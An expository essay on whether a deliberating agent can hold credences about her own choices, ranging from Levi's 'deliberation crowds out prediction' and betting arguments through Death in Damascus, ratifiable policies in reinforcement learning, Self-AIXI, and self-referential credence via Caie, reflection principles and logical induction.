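A player of rock-paper-scissors can assign a probability to each of her opponent's moves. Several philosophers, including Isaac Levi, hold that she cannot or should not do the same for her own moves while she is still choosing. Levi summed up the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The thesis is about a person's credence in statements such as "I will play rock", which is the probability she assigns to them. It applies to anyone who is choosing, such as a diner deciding between red and white wine, and not only to contrary agents.

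Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of the claim that deliberation excludes self-prediction. According to the weak thesis, a person choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. According to the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis has some appeal, since a diner who is certain that she will order red wine seems to have nothing left to decide. The strong thesis is more surprising because, as Hájek points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), an undecided diner can still judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that a glass of petrol is less likely than either.

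### The betting argument

A common way to measure credences is by bets. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell a bet for $45 that pays $100 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.45, and this is taken to be her credence. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that this method fails when the bet is about the bettor's own act.

Suppose white wine is worth 4 dollars more than red to a diner. She would accept a bet that costs 10 dollars and pays 15 if she orders red, because she could order red and gain 5 dollars, which is more than the 4 she gives up. She would decline a bet that costs 4 dollars and pays 6 if she orders red, because it would gain her only 2. The ratio of price to payment is 2/3 in both cases, so no betting rate for "I will order red" explains why she treats the bets differently. She accepts a bet on ordering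 red only if the payment minus the price is more than 4 dollars. Spohn concluded that decision theories should contain no probabilities for acts.

Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the diner is certain to order red once she has bought the bet. If she doubted this, she might refuse the first bet too. The argument can be restated with the weaker assumption that offering the bet makes her more likely to order red, so her response cannot show how likely she was to order it before the offer. But a bet offered on Monday about Friday's wine also gives her a reason to order red on Friday. This version therefore implies that she has no credence on Monday about Friday's order, yet Levi accepts that people can have credences about their future choices.

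Rabinowicz concludes that credences differ from betting rates whenever the offer of a bet affects the event. In Hájek's example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if falling asleep would win him a million dollars, he would lie awake trying. This doesn't show that he had no credence before the offer.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a different betting argument. Suppose that the diner can buy a bet that pays 10 dollars if she orders white, the wine she prefers. If she buys the bet and orders white, she loses no money at any price up to 10 dollars. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will order white. Levi also holds that an option is available to a person only if she has not ruled out that she will take it. The diner's certainty rules out red, so white is the only available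 option and there is nothing for the principles of rational choice to exclude. To keep those principles useful, Levi rejects the assumption that the diner has credences about which wine she will order.

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do one of them. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he is unsure he will change lanes. Levi answers that the diner controls both the bet and the order, so she cannot be in doubt.

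Hájek questions other steps. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she were, she might have to deliberate to find out which option is the rational one. And a diner who is certain that she won't order red wine can still order it.

Levi's own position is weaker than his slogan suggests. He accepts that a deliberating agent could assign credences to her options, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" because she should not use them to calculate what the options are worth. Spohn similarly argued that a person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that a useless credence need not be harmful, so the diner has no reason to discard one she had before she began to deliberate. It might even save her time, since she need not think hard about an option that looks bad and that she is unlikely to choose.

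The strong thesis also affects credences about other things. Suppose the diner thinks that she has a 50 per cent chance of a headache if she orders red and a 10 per cent chance if she orders white. If her credence in a headache is 0.3, her credence in ordering red must be

(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5.

If she cannot have a credence about the wine, she cannot have one about the headache. Spohn accepted this consequence. Hájek considers it a problem, and adds that her credence in ordering red would have to vanish when she began deliberating and reappear when she finished, without any evidence to justify either change.

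### The argument from freedom

Another argument for the thesis appeals to freedom. According to this argument, a person deliberating about an act has to regard it as up to her, but to predict it she has to regard it as an event with causes outside her control, and she cannot do both at once. Rabinowicz relates this to Immanuel Kant's distinction between seeing an action as part of nature and seeing it as free.

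Hájek replies that a waiter can be 90 per cent confident that the diner will order red and still regard her as a free agent. The diner can also predict what she will freely order next Tuesday. Neither prediction denies her freedom, so her own credence about tonight's order need not deny it either. Some defenders compare the two points of view to the duck-rabbit drawing, which one can see as either animal but not as both at once. Hájek answers that a person can have a credence without attending to it, so she does not need to hold both points of view in mind at once.

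The philosopher Huw Price argues that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own actions, which overrides any prediction based on evidence. Hájek thinks this supports the opposite conclusion. If the diner has better information than the waiter, such as a slight inclination towards red that only she can notice, he has more reason to give up his credence about her choice than she has to give up hers.

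Liu and Price defend the thesis as a special case of transparency. Roughly, when a person asks herself whether she will order red wine, she answers by considering whether to order it, not by studying herself as an observer would. They also hold that the dispute between Levi and his critic James Joyce depends largely on how each uses words such as "intention" and "prediction".

An example in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) shows that predicting an act differs from deciding on it. Neuroscientists who have put a thought-controlling chip in a volunteer's brain tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will go, though she has not decided to. A decision would also give her a view of her future, but one based on reasons for acting instead of evidence about what is likely. This difference alone does not show that a person cannot both predict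 an act and decide on it at the same time.

### No credence, no accurate credence, or no use for one

"Deliberation crowds out prediction" can mean that a deliberating agent cannot have a credence about what she will do, that she cannot always have an accurate one, or that she should not use it in deciding. Arguments for one claim may not support the others. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis as a claim about what it is rational to take into account, while Hájek's main target is the claim that a rational agent has no credence about what she will do while deliberating.

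Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) concerns accuracy and uses the example of Bob, who refuses to do something if a machine shows him a probability of 50 per cent or more that he will do it, and does it if the probability is lower. The machine is 99 per cent accurate when Bob doesn't see its predictions, but no prediction it shows him is correct, as with the voters in the underdog election.

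Askell notes that Bob might also be his own predictor. If his credence that he will dance is 0.7, he won't dance. He therefore has a credence about his own act, but it poorly predicts what he does. Askell suggests that Bob might be unable to defy his own prediction if he cannot help forming an accurate one between intending to act and acting, when it is too late to change his mind.

Bob's case also bears on whether people should use such credences when deciding what to do. Joyce holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". Askell replies that if Bob enjoys defying predictions, his beliefs about what he will do affect how much he will enjoy doing it, so he can reasonably take them into account.

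### Death in Damascus

An agent with ordinary tastes can also face a choice whose value depends on her own credence. In an example that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in the 1970s, Death will come for a woman tomorrow, and she can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts she will be. If she is in the other city, she escapes.

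Suppose escape is worth 10 and making the trip subtracts 1. Let x be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. She knows that Death predicts her well, so x is also her credence that Death is in Aleppo. If she goes, she escapes with probability 1 − x, so going is worth 10(1 − x) − 1 = 9 − 10x. If she stays, she escapes with probability x, so staying is worth 10x.

| Credence in going | Value of going | Value of staying | Better option |
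|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | go |
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 | go |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | equal |
| 0.7 | 2 | 7 | stay |
| 1 | −1 | 10 | stay |

These are the values that causal decision theory uses. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K).

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. The probability of A does not appear in the formula, but her credence x that she will go to Aleppo still affects the value of both acts, because the hypotheses "Death is in Aleppo" and "Death is in Damascus" have probabilities x and 1 − x.

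Evidential decision theory avoids this by evaluating each act by what it would indicate. If Death is always right, going indicates that he is in Aleppo, so going is worth −1, while staying indicates that he is in Damascus, so staying is worth 0. An evidential agent therefore stays, whatever x is.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of small revisions, in which the agent raises her credence in the acts that look better than her present mix. Suppose the woman changes x by 0.02 times the difference between the two values, which is 9 − 20x. If she starts at 0.9, she moves to 0.72, then to 0.612, and approaches 0.45. If she used 0.1 instead of 0.02, she would overshoot 0.45. Starting from 0.2, she would move to 0.7 and then alternate between the two forever.

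The two acts are equally good at x = 0.45. This fixed point comes from topology rather than diagonalisation, since its existence depends only on 9 − 20x changing continuously from positive to negative.

The reaction function is not continuous, though. The woman's best response is to go for certain when x is below 0.45 and to stay for certain when x is above it. At exactly 0.45 she has no reason to prefer either city, so any probability of going is a best response, including 0.45, which is therefore a fixed point. A reflective oracle similarly has to be allowed to answer at random at the threshold. Bob's behaviour also jumps, at one half, but he has no fixed point because his rule specifies what he does at exactly 50 per cent.

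When her credence reaches 0.45, the woman has decided if deciding means finishing her deliberation, but not if it means settling on a city. In Hájek's summary of Skyrms's theory, the agent's credence in the chosen act is close to 1 when she decides, so the woman at 0.45 has not decided. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius uses a similar model but lets deliberation end wherever the credences settle, and he calls the result a mixed decision. Once the woman resolves to go to Aleppo, x rises towards 1 and staying looks better. She could instead let a random device send her to Aleppo with probability 0.45. She would then have decided to follow the device, and her credence would match her chance of going.

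### Which policies a learning program can settle on

Decision theorists call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who takes into account that she has made it. In Death in Damascus, neither going nor staying is ratifiable, but using the device is. It is not quite the best policy, however. If a device sends her to Aleppo with probability p and Death predicts p, her average result is

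p(9 − 10p) + (1 − p)10p = 19p − 20p².

The expected payoff is highest when the probability of going, p, is 0.475. It is 4.5125 there, compared with 4.5 at p = 0.45. But at p = 0.475 staying is worth 4.75 and going only 4.25, so an agent who treated Death's prediction as fixed would want to stay more often. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn such choices by trial and error. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the reward for each action and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks its actions. The program needs no credences about its own acts, but its policy plays the role of x if its environment reacts to that policy. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving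 car once they know that cars of its type always drive cautiously.

Bell and colleagues prove that if the learner's policy converges, its limit is ratifiable in every situation that the learner meets infinitely often. They assume that in the long run the learner almost always takes an action with the highest estimate, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become correct for the limiting policy. The result follows because if the limiting policy included an action worse than another, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from that policy.

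In their version of Newcomb's problem, the second box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the learner takes only that box. Taking one box yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. Taking both looks better for every p, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, because p is then 0, while always taking one box would earn 10. A learner that stops trying the alternative could still settle on one box, because it might never learn what taking both yields.

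The generalisation of Brouwer's theorem that guarantees reflective oracles also guarantees a ratifiable policy whenever the rewards and the surroundings depend continuously on the policy. The learner may still fail to find it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, travelling carries no penalty, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from random trials that become rarer over time. Its policy never gives the two cities equal probability, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away again.

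### An agent that predicts its own actions

Some agents assign probabilities to their own actions. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans by searching through all its possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a variant called Self-AIXI that replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. Besides its hypotheses about the environment, Self-AIXI has hypotheses about which policy it is following, and it updates these by Bayes' rule whenever it acts. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow its predictions.

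Suppose an agent can turn right and receive a reward of 8, or turn left into a room with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. If AIXI knew all this, it would plan to press the better button, so it would turn left. If Self-AIXI predicts with probability only 0.7 that it will press the better button, it values turning left at 7 and turns right. It would press the better button if it entered the room, but if it never enters, it may never correct its prediction.

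Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses. The second is, roughly, that the behaviour the agent predicts for itself falls short of the best possible by not much more after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The second assumption fails in the room with the buttons if the agent never learns, but Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds except in unusual cases.

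Self-AIXI's method is compatible with Levi's view that people can predict their future choices but should not use predictions of the choice they are making now. Its hypotheses assign a probability to the action it is about to take, but it ignores this probability when it compares its options.

### A sentence about one's credence in that sentence

Self-reference can cause trouble for credences even when no act depends on them. Take a formal language that can express statements about an agent's credences, and write P(⌜φ⌝) for the agent's credence in the sentence φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that

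L ↔ P(⌜L⌝) < 1/2

is provable. L is therefore equivalent to "my credence in L is below 1/2".

An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and give every provable sentence probability 1. Coherent credences give provably equivalent sentences the same probability. Suppose that the agent also knows its own credences exactly. If its credence in a sentence is below 1/2, it is certain of that fact, and if its credence is at least 1/2, it is certain of that. There are two cases:

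- If the credence in L is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is below 1/2. This is equivalent to L, so the credence in L is 1.
- If the credence in L is at least 1/2, the agent is certain that it is at least 1/2. This is equivalent to the negation of L, so the credence in L is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no agent with a credence in L is both coherent and exactly aware of its own credences. L itself is not paradoxical, since it is true if the agent's credence in it is 0.3 and false if that credence is 0.8. Its truth depends on the agent's credence, just as Bob's response depends on a prediction.

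### Caie's argument for incoherence

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that rationality can require incoherent credences. A rational agent, he held, can be aware of its own credences, and the argument above shows that such an agent cannot always be coherent. He also gave an argument from accuracy. Score an agent's credences in L and in its negation by quadratic loss, the rule under which the newspaper fined its forecaster, so that lower scores are better. If the agent gives L a credence of 1/2 and its negation a credence of 1, L is false and the total loss is

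(1/2)² + 0² = 0.25.

These credences are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. The best coherent choice is 1/2 for each sentence, with a loss of 0.5. Philosophers often defend coherence by arguing that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever the truth is. Caie's example shows that this argument is not enough when the truth depends on the credences.

Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that Caie's standard has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, if the sentence "L and L" is added to the list, the standard recommends different credences in L and "L and L", which obviously mean the same. With a credence of 1/2 in L, both sentences are false, so a credence of 0 in "L and L" gives the lowest loss.

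Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2019 that agents should fit their credences to the world and not choose them for their effect on it. If we hold fixed that L is false, a credence of 0 in L is more accurate than 1/2, and it is coherent with a credence of 1 in the negation. This answers Caie's argument from accuracy, but it does not tell the agent what to believe, because L would be true if the agent adopted a credence of 0. An agent that knows its credences exactly therefore has a reason to revise whatever credence it has in L, much as the traveller has a reason to abandon whichever city she chooses.

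One can also reject Caie's first argument by denying that a rational agent must know its credences exactly.

### Giving up exact self-knowledge

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed this idea in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). By Tarski's theorem, a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. They asked whether a theory could instead describe its own probabilities, and proposed the following reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

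if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The agent is therefore certain that its credence lies in each open interval (one that excludes its endpoints) that actually contains it. If its credence in rain is 0.3, it is certain that this credence lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001. The principle does not require the agent to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.3.

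The principle rules out every value of P(L) except 1/2. If P(L) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and P(L) would be 0. With P(L) at 1/2, the agent is certain that P(L) is within any given positive distance of 1/2, but assigns a probability of only 1/2 to P(L) being below 1/2. P(L) is not below 1/2, so the agent is uncertain about a fact concerning its own credence.

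The contradiction would return if the principle also covered intervals that include their endpoints. The agent's credence of 1/2 lies in the interval from 1/2 to 1, so the agent would be certain that its credence was at least 1/2, and P(L) would be 0.

Christiano and colleagues proved that for any consistent theory in a suitable language without the symbol P, coherent credences exist that satisfy the principle and make the agent certain of the theory. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem behind reflective oracles. It gives no method for calculating the credences, and if the theory includes ordinary arithmetic, no program can calculate them. A program that approximated them closely could separate every provable sentence, which has probability 1, from every refutable one, which has probability 0. A diagonal argument shows that no program that halts on every input can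 do this.

### Credences that improve over time

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues presented a computable alternative. Their program assigns a credence to each sentence every day and improves them as it proves more theorems. They treat the credences as market prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the program's credence in the sentence on that day.

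Traders are efficient programs that decide how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. At any time, the pricing program has not yet ruled out some assignments of truth values to sentences, and a trader's shares have a possible value under each one. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth never falls below some fixed limit but can grow without bound. Garrabrant and colleagues call the pricing program a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

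For each day n, let Lₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Lₙ on day n is below 1/2". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of Lₙ on day n approaches 1/2 as n increases. Suppose the price were below 0.49 on infinitely many days. Lₙ would be true on each of those days, so a trader could repeatedly buy shares for less than 49 cents that each eventually pay a dollar, and so exploit the market. If the price were above 0.51 on infinitely many days, Lₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling shares. The same argument works for any distance from 1/2, however small.

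A trader that bought below 1/2 and sold at 1/2 or above would profit every day, whatever the price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring each order to change continuously with the prices. A trader that switches from buying to selling around 1/2 must then trade almost nothing when the price is very close to 1/2. Continuity also lets the program use Brouwer's theorem to find suitable prices each day.

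The prices cannot approach 1/2 from only one side. If they stayed below 1/2 from some day on, every later Lₙ would be true, and a trader could gain about 50 cents a day by buying one share daily. If they stayed at or above 1/2, every later Lₙ would be false, and a trader could gain about as much by selling. So Lₙ is true on infinitely many days and false on infinitely many others.

A logical inductor also assigns approximately accurate probabilities to statements about its own credences. If its current credence in a sentence is well inside an interval, it assigns probability near 1 to the statement that the credence lies in that interval, and the margin required shrinks over time. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful bound on how long this takes, and their program is far too slow to run in practice.
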